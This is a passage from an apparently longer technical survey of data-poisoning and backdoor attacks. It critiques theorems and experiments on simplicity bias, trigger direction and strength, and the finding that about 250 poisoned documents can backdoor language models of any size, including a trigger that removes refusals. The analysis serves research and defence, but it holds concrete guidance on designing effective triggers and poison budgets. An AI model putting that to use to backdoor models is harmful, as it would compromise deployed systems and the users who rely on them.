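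This effect may arise partly because private models learn less of everything. With gradients clipped at their median length, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86% without privacy to 61% at a privacy budget of 15 and 44% at a budget of 1. MNIST gives clearer evidence, because the required group size still rose while accuracy stayed at 95% or more. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't use privacy to stop a group from influencing its model without making the model uncompetitive.

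The formal privacy guarantee covers only very small groups of records. For k records, the factor eᵇ becomes eᵏᵇ. Suppose b is 1 and a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of giving some input the poisoner's label. Ignoring the tiny allowance, 5 poisoned records can raise that chance to at most about 15%. For 7 records the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a finer analysis of DP-SGD to guarantee a minimum accuracy when an attacker changes a given number of training examples, and improves on earlier guarantees for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

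Tests of DP-SGD against actual backdoors have had mixed results. In *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for studying how defences interact, DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters as long as few examples were poisoned. At a privacy budget of 1, accuracy fell by up to 7.6 points from a baseline of about 96%. The paper also cites earlier studies of simpler models that disagree. One found that private models can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. Another attributed the whole benefit to gradient clipping, and found it only at privacy budgets too loose for any formal guarantee.

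## Stochastic gradient descent and its preference for simple features

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, favours simple patterns over complicated ones, even when every training example has equal weight. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Because of it, a group's success can depend on which part of the input carries its signal, and the bound for optimal classifiers does not account for this.

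### Where the preference comes from

SGD starts from small random weights. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. A weight moves far only if many examples push it in the same direction.

Suppose each input has two coordinates, and either one is enough to predict the label. Positive examples have x₁ = 1 and negative ones have x₁ = −1. Negative examples have x₂ = 0, while half the positive examples have x₂ = 1 and half have x₂ = −1. Every example pushes the weight on x₁ in the same direction. The positive examples at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 push the weight on x₂ in opposite directions, so these pushes cancel at the start of training. By the time the network could learn x₂, it already classifies the data correctly with x₁, so learning x₂ would reduce the loss only slightly.

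In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their inputs had d coordinates in all, these two and many more that were pure noise. After training, the weights on x₁ are roughly √d times as large as those on x₂, which barely move from their initial values. The test error is still tiny. The result holds even if the gap between the two classes is much narrower along x₁ than along x₂.

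### Networks that ignore useful features

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that needs only a single threshold has a boundary with one piece. If the two labels alternate in k bands, or slabs, along the feature, the boundary needs k−1 pieces.

They trained networks on data with one simple feature and many five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the five-slab features at once changed no predictions, even in a wide network trained with 249 of them. They also stacked MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs,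 pairing every automobile with a zero and every truck with a one. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, they added noise to the simple feature, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with seven-slab features that predicted every label. The Bayes-optimal error was therefore zero, but the trained networks still relied on the noisy feature alone and got about 5% of the test examples wrong, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. With the noisy feature removed, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and made no mistakes.

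### When the preference holds

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these data sets were artificial because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. "Simple" has no settled definition either. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures that do not agree with one another, including how slowly a function varies and how many linear regions it has. According to research reviewed in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a linear classifier can explain most of what a network does early in training, and the network learns more complex functions later.

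The bias comes partly from the network rather than from SGD. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that networks tend towards simple functions even before training, and argues that this tendency is more useful for some types of image task than for others. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks designed to favour complex functions instead, using specialised activation functions. It also describes 2026 work on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which the bias towards simple functions was so strong that researchers could construct noisy data sets the models failed to learn.

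The optimiser also affects the preference for simple features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. On artificial data with several clusters, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the Bayes-optimal boundary. Adam also generalised better on data sets with misleading simple features.

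More data can weaken the preference as well. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the total bits needed to describe the rule and then the training labels given the rule. In the noisy example above, the simple feature leaves 10% of the labels undetermined, and each of those labels takes one bit to describe. If the slab rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simple rule, it gives a shorter total only beyond 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this calculation predicts. A group that relies on a network ignoring some feature may therefore lose its advantage as the platform collects more data.

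### A bound based on a surrogate distribution

Ben-Dov and colleagues prove a theorem about how this preference affects planted signals. If a model fails to learn a pattern in the clean data, that pattern can't counteract the group's planted signal. The model may then behave like the optimal classifier for a simpler clean distribution.

Call this surrogate distribution Q₀. Mixing it with the group's examples in the usual proportions gives αP* + (1−α)Q₀. Three quantities then determine the bound:

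- ξ′ is the probability of the signal set under Q₀, and takes the place of ξ.
- Δ′ is the label gap under Q₀, and takes the place of Δ.
- ω measures how badly the surrogate describes the trained model. It is the share of signal inputs, drawn from P*, on which the model and the optimal classifier for the surrogate mixture give different labels.

The theorem states that

S(α) ≥ max over Q₀ of { 1 − ω/(1−ω) − ((1−α)/α) · Δ′ξ′ }.

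The proof starts from the earlier bound, which shows that the optimal classifier for the surrogate mixture succeeds with probability at least 1 − ((1−α)/α)Δ′ξ′. The trained model disagrees with this classifier on a fraction ω of the signal inputs, so its success probability is lower by at most ω. The published penalty, ω/(1−ω), is somewhat larger than necessary. Neither penalty needs to be divided by α, because ω measures disagreement only on the signal inputs.

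Suppose 2% of clean resumes contain a certain phrase, and a complicated combination of other words determines which half of those have the target label. The true label gap is one, so the original bound guarantees nothing to a group with 1% of the data. If the model never learns the combination, it may treat the clean labels of resumes with the phrase as coin tosses. Under a surrogate with such labels, Δ′ is zero. If the model also matches that surrogate's optimal classifier on every signal input, ω is zero and the group succeeds completely.

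Every choice of Q₀ gives a valid lower bound, so the theorem uses the one that gives the highest bound. A badly chosen surrogate gives a weak bound, but it is still valid.

This freedom is also the theorem's main weakness. Computing ω requires the trained model's predictions, and anyone who has those can measure the group's success directly. With no restriction on Q₀, the bound can equal that measurement. If the surrogate contains no signal inputs, ξ′ is zero and the optimal classifier gives every signal input the target label, so ω is the trained model's failure rate. With the smaller penalty, the bound is then 1−ω, which is the success rate.

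The theorem can therefore describe any outcome after the fact. To predict an outcome, a group has to use what it knows about the algorithm to choose Q₀ before training, and show that ω will be small. Ben-Dov and colleagues have in mind a surrogate without the complicated features, but they give no general way to choose one in advance and show that ω will be small.

### Whether the new bound is ever worse

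Ben-Dov and colleagues' bound can be smaller than the original one when the classifier is imperfect. They state that it can't be, because choosing Q₀ = P₀ recovers the original bound, but the original ε covers the whole distribution while ω covers only signal inputs. In the earlier counterexample, where the classifier ignores the dash, the original bound guarantees 99% success. With Q₀ = P₀, ω is 1 and the new bound guarantees nothing. The group's actual success is zero, so the new bound should be lower.

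The corrected theorem of Hardt and colleagues measures ε input by input on the signal set. With Q₀ = P₀, the new bound matches theirs when ε is zero but can be weaker otherwise. In the earlier example of a platform with 100,000 users, 1,000 members and 99 outsiders, suppose all the outsiders fall on inputs that receive 110 of the members' examples. The target label leads there by 110 to 99, so an optimal classifier would give the group complete success. A model that gets only those inputs wrong has a success rate of 89% and an ε of about 0.026. The input-by-input bound, with the required lead of 2ε, guarantees exactly 89%. With Q₀ = P₀, ω is 0.11 and the new bound guarantees only about 78%.

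A different surrogate brings the guarantee back to 89%. If Q₀ has 110 outsiders at those inputs instead of 99, the labels tie, and an optimal classifier that breaks ties against the group matches the model everywhere. So the claim is true for the best surrogate, though not for the reason given. It holds because the best surrogate can reproduce the true success rate, which no correct lower bound can exceed.

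### A signal in a complex feature

Ben-Dov and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments. They say they trained with SGD, but their appendix lists Adam, which *The Rich and the Simple* found to be less biased towards simple features than SGD.

The slab experiment used points with two coordinates. A single threshold on x₁ separated the labels. The labels also alternated along x₂ in 2, 4, 6 or 8 slabs, so a set of thresholds on x₂ could separate them too. The group, which accounted for at most 25% of the data, wanted the model to label every point with x₂ below zero as positive. Its success increased with the number of slabs.

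The bound for an optimal classifier doesn't change with the number of slabs. In every version, about half the clean data lies below zero on x₂, and some of it has the other label, so ξ = 1/2 and Δ = 1. With these values, the bound gives no guarantee unless the group's share exceeds one third.

The optimal label at each point gives a more detailed prediction. If the group changes only x₂ and spreads its points evenly over the lower half, then with four slabs a quarter of its points have an x₁ typical of negative examples and an x₂ typical of positive ones. Clean data never contains that combination, so the optimal classifier gives those points the poison's label. Adding the half of the group's points whose x₁ is already typical of positive examples gives a success rate of at least 75% for a group of any size. The same holds with eight slabs. With two slabs, if the lower one is negative, the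 success rate is 50% for groups below one third.

The networks did much worse, with success rates between about 35% and 55%. A model that ignored x₂ would label points by x₁ and score 50%, since half the altered points are on the positive side. The experiment therefore shows that a more complex feature competes less with the group, but it is little evidence that the network learned the group's signal.

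Ben-Dov and colleagues explain the result with a surrogate in which x₂ carries no information about the label. As the number of slabs grows, the network more closely resembles the optimal classifier for that surrogate, so ω falls. But ξ′ stays at one half and Δ′ at one, so for a group of 25% the remaining term is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the bound is below zero even if ω is zero.

### Digits paired with photographs

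The next experiment adapted the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. Each image combined a digit with a photograph of a truck or an automobile. The photograph always determined the label, and the researchers varied how well the digit predicted it. At a correlation of 1, automobiles always came with the digit zero and trucks with the digit one. At a correlation of 0.5, the digit was random in half the images, and at a correlation of 0 it was random in all of them.

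Members replaced the photograph with one of 100 chosen photographs and labeled the pair "truck". The 100 photographs showed automobiles in one version and trucks in the other. The group's share was at most 5%. In both versions, the group's success fell as the digit became more predictive. When the digit was informative, very small groups had little success with the automobile photographs. Ben-Dov and colleagues attribute this to competition from clean examples of automobiles.

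The truck version contradicts the optimal-classifier analysis most directly. Truck photographs are already labelled "truck" in the clean data, so Δ is zero and an optimal classifier gives the group complete success, whatever the digit. A network that has learned to classify by the digit does not. This is as much an ordinary failure to recognise trucks as a result about poisoning, because a network that classified by the photograph would give the group success without any poisoned examples.

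An optimal classifier needs a larger group for automobile photographs. The 100 photographs come from a collection of 5,000, so ξ is about 2%. If all zeros are treated as the same, and all ones are too, the poison outnumbers the clean examples at every pair once α exceeds about 2% when the digits are random, or about 4% when they are perfectly predictive. Once α reaches 5%, the correlation should no longer matter.

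A real network gains little accuracy from using the photograph when the digit already predicts the label so well. Membership doesn't affect the digit, and half of the members have a one, which already goes with "truck". If members make up 5% of the training data, only 2.5% of the data contradicts the digit. In the earlier experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks kept relying on a simple feature even though it misclassified 5% of the examples.

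### Why the two results seem to conflict

When the network ignored the feature carrying the group's signal, the group did better in the slab experiment but worse in the paired-image experiment. Ben-Dov and colleagues reconcile the results by choosing a different kind of surrogate for each. In the slab experiment, both features predict the label perfectly, and the surrogate removes the information in the complex feature. In the paired images, when the digits are only weakly predictive, the network has to use the photographs. A surrogate without the photographs would describe the network badly, so they choose one in which the digit carries little information. This surrogate describes the network well only while the real correlation between digit and label is low, so the guarantee weakens as that correlation rises.

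This account is consistent, but it depends on knowing which features the network learned to use. A simpler explanation may cover much of both results. If a network ignores the part of the input that carries the signal, it gives the target label to about half the altered inputs, because the other part points to each label equally often. With few slabs, the network uses x₂ as evidence against the target label, so the success rate starts below one half. Making x₂ harder to learn removes that evidence and raises the rate towards one half. With random digits, the network uses the photographs and can learn the group's label for them, so the success rate can be near 100%. Making the digits more predictive then lowers it towards one half.

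When a network ignores a feature, this removes the clean pattern that competes with a group's signal, but it also hides the signal. The surrogate argument is most useful when the network does not learn the clean pattern but still learns the signal.

### A signal in a simple feature

The strip experiment comes closer to that case. The researchers spread points evenly over a square divided into 2, 4, 6 or 8 horizontal strips with alternating labels, so the horizontal coordinate, x₁, carried no information about the label. The group tried to make the model label the whole left half as positive, which requires only one threshold on x₁. The researchers stopped training before the network had learned all the strips. With more strips, a smaller group could reach a given success rate.

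An optimal classifier would behave the same way for any number of strips. If members spread their points evenly over the left half, their examples are twice as dense there as they would be over the whole square. In the negative strips, they outnumber the clean examples once 2α exceeds 1−α, which means α is above one third. The group's success rate is 50% below that share, from the strips that are already positive, and 100% above it.

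A network that has learned nothing about the strips can use only x₁. If the group makes up 10% of the data, the left half contains that 10% plus clean examples making up another 45%, half of them positive. Positive examples are then 32.5/55, or 59%, of the left half, so the network labels all of it positive. A group of any size would succeed. Networks that have learned some of the strips should fall between this case and the optimal one. This fits the experiment, where success still depended on the group's size.

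The same reasoning suggests a surrogate that a group could choose in advance, with the clean points in the same places but labels decided by coin tosses. Its label gap is zero. It assumes that the strips are too complicated to learn in the time available, which somebody could test before the attack. Ben-Dov and colleagues use a less convenient surrogate, which puts most of its probability on one thin strip and the rest on the region where the stopped model predicts accurately. Nobody knows that region until the model exists.

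They also remark that Hardt and colleagues' analysis misses this effect because it always places the classifier's errors inside the signal set, whereas early stopping leaves them mostly outside. The corrected theorem already ignores errors outside the signal set, but it can't represent an error inside the set that helps the group, because it counts every departure from the optimum against the group. Below a share of one third, any success above 50% in the strip experiment requires such helpful errors, because the network must label points positive where the mixture's optimal label is negative.

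Early stopping doesn't help every signal. In the resume experiments, fewer passes through the data reduced the group's success, even though the dash was a single, unique character. The network still needed time to learn the dash, and the clean data had no competing pattern that shorter training could keep the network from learning. A group choosing a signal therefore has to know how quickly the network will learn both the signal and the clean patterns that compete with it. Ben-Dov and colleagues note that this takes more knowledge of the training algorithm than exploiting some of the reweighting methods does.

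## Backdoor triggers: direction and strength

When inputs are lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, an attacker can add the same trigger to every input. The trigger's direction is which pixels it changes and in what proportions, and its strength is its length as a vector. Faint and bright versions of the same patch in the same corner have the same direction but different strengths.

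Two theories of this attack give the same best direction but appear to conflict on strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger triggers work better. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, find that beyond a certain point, a stronger trigger in the training data makes the attack less successful. Wang and colleagues assume a learner that approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier, while Flynn and colleagues study linear models. But on the data that Flynn and colleagues assume, the attack's success against the optimal classifier also peaks and then falls, so the difference in learners doesn't explain the conflict.

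### A learner that approaches the optimum

In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. Their upper bounds, described earlier, combine the model's average loss on the poisoned mixture with a term for how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. This term depends on the chance that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction.

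More data reduces the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, but not the overlap between them. Where clean and poisoned examples with different labels overlap, even the optimal classifier gets some of them wrong. A longer trigger reduces the overlap. For a given length, the overlap is smallest when the trigger points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a strong trigger and a low-variance direction.

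For Gaussian (bell-shaped) data with standard deviation σ along the trigger, the overlap is at most about exp(−s²/(32σ²)), where s is the trigger's length. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's loss, on clean and on triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as the loss of a model trained on clean data. If that loss shrinks like n^(−γ) as the number of examples n grows, the overlap has to shrink as fast, which it does when

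s² ≥ 32γσ² ln n.

They also prove that the attack fails when s² is below some smaller multiple of ln n. The required length therefore grows slowly with the data set, rising by about 22% from 10,000 examples to a million. It grows because the clean model improves with more data and the poisoned model has to match it, not because extra data weakens the trigger.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that the learner's loss on the poisoned mixture shrinks at the same rate as a clean model's loss on clean data. Wang and colleagues argue that this nearly always holds, because the label probabilities of both distributions usually belong to the same broad class of functions. Their examples are nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, whose squared error often shrinks like n^(−2/(p+2)) with n training samples in p dimensions.

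The assumption is reasonable for flexible learners in a few dimensions. It fails for a linear model whenever no linear rule matches the mixture's label probabilities, because the loss then levels off above zero. In many dimensions, the rate is too slow to be practical. A small CIFAR-10 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so halving the error at that rate would take 2¹⁵³⁷ times as much data. The theory also applies when the inputs are features that a network has already extracted, which may have far fewer dimensions. The share α stays fixed, and Wang and colleagues leave open what happens if it shrinks as the data set grows.

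One experiment tested the effect of trigger direction and length using kernel smoothing, which predicts a label from a weighted average of nearby training labels. The centres of the two classes were six units apart, and each class had a variance of 3 along the line between the centres and 1/2 at right angles to it. The training set had 100 examples, 20% of them poisoned. The triggers had lengths of 1, 3 or 5 and pointed in one of five directions. Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the classes, which is the low-variance direction.

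This test cannot separate the effect of low variance from another advantage of the same direction. A trigger along the line between the classes can push inputs of the target class towards the other class, whose clean examples have a label the attacker does not want. The upper bound covers such triggers only if they are very long, at least 24 units in the worst direction tested.

In another test, Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10. The three with subtler triggers than BadNets changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to each dimension's standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the same change look larger where the variance is low.

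### Directions the data never use

If every clean input has the same value in some direction, any trigger in that direction, however faint, moves an input to a place where no clean input occurs. The overlap is then zero, so the attack succeeds under Wang and colleagues' assumption. They use this result to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work on images, which fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

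The result extends to models that generate images or text. In a translation test, inserting the word "Brunson" into the input made the model produce the attackers' chosen word more than 96% of the time. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.3%.

The theorem is about a fixed trigger and a growing amount of data. With a very faint trigger, the model has to change its prediction over a tiny distance, and the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. Wang and colleagues' tests of BadNets on MNIST illustrate the difficulty. They put a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the lower right corner of 5% of the images. MNIST digits are centred, so these pixels are black in practically every clean image, and the theorem predicts that the attack will succeed at any patch brightness. The table shows the results for a ResNet, a standard image network, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where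 the patch was 3 by 3 pixels.

| Patch brightness (0 to 255) | MNIST, triggered | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, triggered | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 51% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 93% |

For triggered images, accuracy means the share that got the attacker's label. At a brightness of 1, the MNIST attack partly failed on both clean and triggered images. The network seems to have responded to the patch unreliably, sometimes giving the attacker's label to clean images. If it had not responded to the patch at all, it would have kept its clean accuracy, because the poisoned images are a small minority for every digit.

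The CIFAR-10 results are harder to relate to the theory. The patch replaced pixels with a fixed value instead of adding to their values, so a darker patch isn't necessarily a weaker trigger. On a bright sky, a nearly black patch changes the image more than a slightly lighter one.

### Linear models with as many dimensions as examples

Flynn and colleagues allow the training trigger and the test trigger to differ in strength. An attacker can make the patch in the training images as bright as they like, but at test time may be limited to, say, a small sticker on a stop sign. Flynn and colleagues therefore hold the test strength fixed and vary the training strength, s.

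The clean data consist of two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance and opposite means. The attacker adds the trigger to negative examples that make up a share α of the whole training set and relabels them as positive. The learner fits a linear model by minimising a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights.

The analysis uses the proportional regime, where the number of dimensions p and the number of examples n grow together and their ratio κ = p/n approaches a constant. A population-level analysis assumes unlimited data, which corresponds to κ = 0. The CIFAR-10 experiments below are far from that limit, with κ at about 0.32.

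The attack's influence depends on the trigger alignment, which is how strongly the model's weights point in the trigger's direction. For the squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the alignment is close to

As / (B + Cs²).

A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on s. The alignment rises until s = √(B/C), where it equals A/(2√(BC)), and then falls.

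A faint trigger barely distinguishes the poisoned examples from ordinary negative ones, so putting weight on it does little to help fit the poisoned labels. With a strong trigger, a small weight on the trigger direction is enough to fit those labels, because a linear model multiplies the weight by the trigger's strength. At test time, a trigger of fixed strength t adds t times this weight to the model's output, so its effect shrinks along with the weight.

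If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, its contribution is s times the alignment:

As² / (B + Cs²).

This rises steadily towards A/C and has no peak. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already analysed this case for linear regression in the proportional regime, using clean data with no difference between the classes. With almost no penalty on the weights, the average output on triggered inputs is αs²/(1+αs²), which approaches the poisoned label of 1. (Their 2025 formula has an extra factor of 2, which would make the output overshoot the label. The later paper's formula gives the value here when the class difference is zero.)

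For the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment falls to zero at least as fast as (ln s)/s, up to a constant, and that it peaks when the data are unlimited. It falls to zero because the best weights approach those the model would learn from the clean examples alone. If we add a weight of 1/√s on the trigger to those weights, the addition shrinks to zero as s grows, but the trigger's contribution to the poisoned examples' scores, about √s, grows without limit, so their loss vanishes.

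The preferred direction is the same as in Wang and colleagues' theory. For the squared loss, the alignment is largest when the trigger lies in the direction of lowest variance. If that variance is σ², the direction enters the formula only through

1 / (λ + τσ²),

where λ is the penalty on large weights and τ is a positive number that doesn't depend on the trigger. In a direction the data never use, σ is zero but λ remains. The penalty makes the large weight that a very faint trigger would need too costly, so the linear model doesn't share the conclusion that any strength above zero is enough.

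### The noise floor

Flynn and colleagues also find that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. A faint trigger leaves the poisoned examples looking like ordinary negative examples with the wrong label, so training on them weakens the weights that separate the classes. With a stronger trigger, the trigger weight accounts for the poisoned labels and those weights recover.

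With unlimited data, weaker class weights need not reduce accuracy. A linear model predicts from the sign of its output, and halving all the weights doesn't change any sign. In the proportional regime, however, fitting p weights to n examples leaves random errors in the weights. These errors add a noise floor proportional to κ to the variance of the model's output. When the class weights shrink, this noise becomes larger relative to the signal, and accuracy falls.

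In the paper's calculation for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, about 80% of the output's variance came from the class signal, about 20% from the noise floor, and less than 0.5% from the trigger. (The paper gives the poisoned share for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.) An analysis that assumes unlimited data sets the noise floor to zero and predicts the same clean accuracy for a very strong trigger as for one with zero strength.

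### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues ran their experiments on the airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images. They added a 2-by-2-pixel patch to the corner of some airplane images and labelled these as automobiles. The poisoned images made up 5% of the data. The patch's strength ranged from 0 to 1.5 in training and was 0.5 in testing. A strength of 0.5 changes each affected colour value by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

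With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger became stronger, while the attack's success rose to a peak and then declined. The theoretical predictions closely matched these curves, as did results on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance. The same patterns appeared in ResNet-18, a deep network to which the linear theory doesn't apply.

To test the effect of direction, they trained ResNet-18 with triggers in 20 directions of different variance, with both strengths set to 0.5. The attack worked best in the low-variance directions. Their proof for the squared loss covers only the alignment, and the attack's success also depends on the class weights and the noise, so the experiment adds evidence about success that the theorem doesn't provide.

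### What the optimal classifier would do

Flynn and colleagues' mixture is simple enough that we can work out the optimal classifier's response. Suppose the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and the classes are far enough apart that clean positive examples are negligible near the negative class. Then an input that otherwise looks negative is either a clean negative example or a poisoned one. Clean negative examples make up 1/2 − α of the data, and poisoned examples make up α.

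Let u be the input's distance from the negative class average, measured along the trigger. For clean negative examples, u follows a bell curve centred at 0, and for poisoned ones a bell curve centred at s, both with standard deviation σ. The optimal classifier gives the positive label where the poisoned examples are more common:

α · exp(−(u−s)²/(2σ²)) > (1/2 − α) · exp(−u²/(2σ²)).

Taking logarithms turns this into a threshold on u:

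u > s/2 + (σ²/s) · ln((1−2α)/(2α)).

A test trigger of strength t succeeds when t plus random variation with standard deviation σ exceeds the threshold. When the training trigger's strength s is small, the threshold is high because the two bell curves nearly coincide and clean examples outnumber poisoned ones. When s is large, the threshold is close to s/2, halfway between the two centres. It then rises with s, so a test trigger of fixed strength eventually falls below it.

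If α is below 25%, the threshold is lowest at

s = σ · √(2 ln((1−2α)/(2α))).

With 5% poison, this is about 2.1σ regardless of the test trigger's strength. The peak can therefore occur without a linear model or a shortage of data.

The next table compares the attack's success against the optimal classifier and against a linear model fitted with squared loss. Both have unlimited data, and the linear model has no penalty on its weights. The poisoned share is 5%, the standard deviation is σ in every direction, and each class average lies 3σ from the midpoint between the classes.

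| Training strength | Optimal, test strength 3σ | Optimal, test strength equal to training | Linear, test strength 3σ | Linear, test strength equal to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 62% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 2σ | 82% | 46% | 12% | 5% |
| 3σ | 78% | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| 4σ | 67% | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| 6σ | 36% | 99.6% | 22% | 83% |
| 8σ | 10% | over 99.9% | 16% | 95% |

With a fixed test trigger, attack success against both learners rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. If the training and test triggers are equally strong, success against both rises steadily with strength. The advice about strength therefore reverses because the test trigger is held fixed, and the peak in the ResNet-18 experiments is not evidence that the network falls short of the optimum.

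With a linear model and a test trigger of 3σ, the attack succeeds on at most about 26% of inputs, and the best training strength is about 4.3σ, compared with 2.1σ for the optimal classifier. The linear model has to add the trigger's contribution to that of the class features, which still point to the negative label, whereas the optimal classifier can determine the label from the trigger alone.

Finite data matter mainly for clean accuracy. Against the optimal classifier, clean accuracy falls and then recovers as the training strength increases. A trigger of zero strength does no harm, because the clean labels keep their majority. At 2.1σ, about 1.8% of clean negative inputs exceed the threshold and get the wrong label, but this falls to 0.5% at 4σ and 0.04% at 6σ. The linear model with unlimited data shows a similar dip and recovery. The steady rise that Flynn and colleagues observed occurs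 only with the noise floor, which makes even the faintest triggers harmful.

Wang and colleagues' requirement that s² grow with ln n depends on their definition of success. In the table, a trigger of 6σ works on 99.6% of inputs when the attacker uses it at full strength in training and at test time. Under their definition, the same attack eventually counts as a failure, because its failure rate on the triggered inputs doesn't fall to zero as the clean model improves.

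The advice to use low-variance directions holds in both theories. For the optimal classifier, it follows from the threshold when the training and test triggers are equally strong, because a smaller σ then separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones more sharply. But if the test trigger is less than half as strong as the training trigger, it falls on the clean side of the midpoint, and a very small σ makes the attack fail almost every time. Flynn and colleagues' test of direction used equal strengths, so it didn't cover this case. An attacker who can control only the training strength would therefore have to match it to the strength possible at test time before choosing the direction with the least variance.

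## Share or number of poisoned examples

Most of the formulas so far express the amount of poison as a share α of the training data, but an attacker has to produce a specific number of examples. If someone plants 250 poisoned documents, α is 0.25% in a set of 100,000 documents and 0.00025% in a set of 100 million. A population-level analysis cannot show whether the second attack is harder than the first, because it assumes unlimited data, where any positive share means infinitely many poisoned examples.

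In the ideal analysis, one poisoned example is enough if no clean example contains the trigger, because any positive share of poisoned examples then determines the optimal label. Real learners usually need more, as the resume experiments showed.

If the trigger also occurs in clean data, the number of clean examples containing it grows with the data set. Suppose a phrase appears once in every billion words of ordinary text. It would appear 12 times in a set of 12 billion words and 260 times in a set of 260 billion. If each occurrence counts equally, 250 poisoned occurrences would easily outweigh the clean ones in the first set but fall just short in the second.

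### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times, producing 72 models.

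The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers had the model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

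The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of about 22 without making the attack less successful.

In this comparison, the larger models also had more data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this may have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. The runs with half and twice the data separate the effects of model size and data size, but only over a fourfold range of data size.

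Their fine-tuning experiments vary the amount of clean data more widely and hold the model fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo. In the Llama experiments, each poisoned example was paired with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and that the model was to refuse. The added clean data consisted only of harmless instructions, so the number of examples that contrasted directly with the poison stayed the same.

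In a third set of experiments, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. But when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples. Batching does not affect the optimal classifier, because it does not change the distribution of the data.

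Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, though further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than the leading models, so the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

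### Different numbers for different tasks

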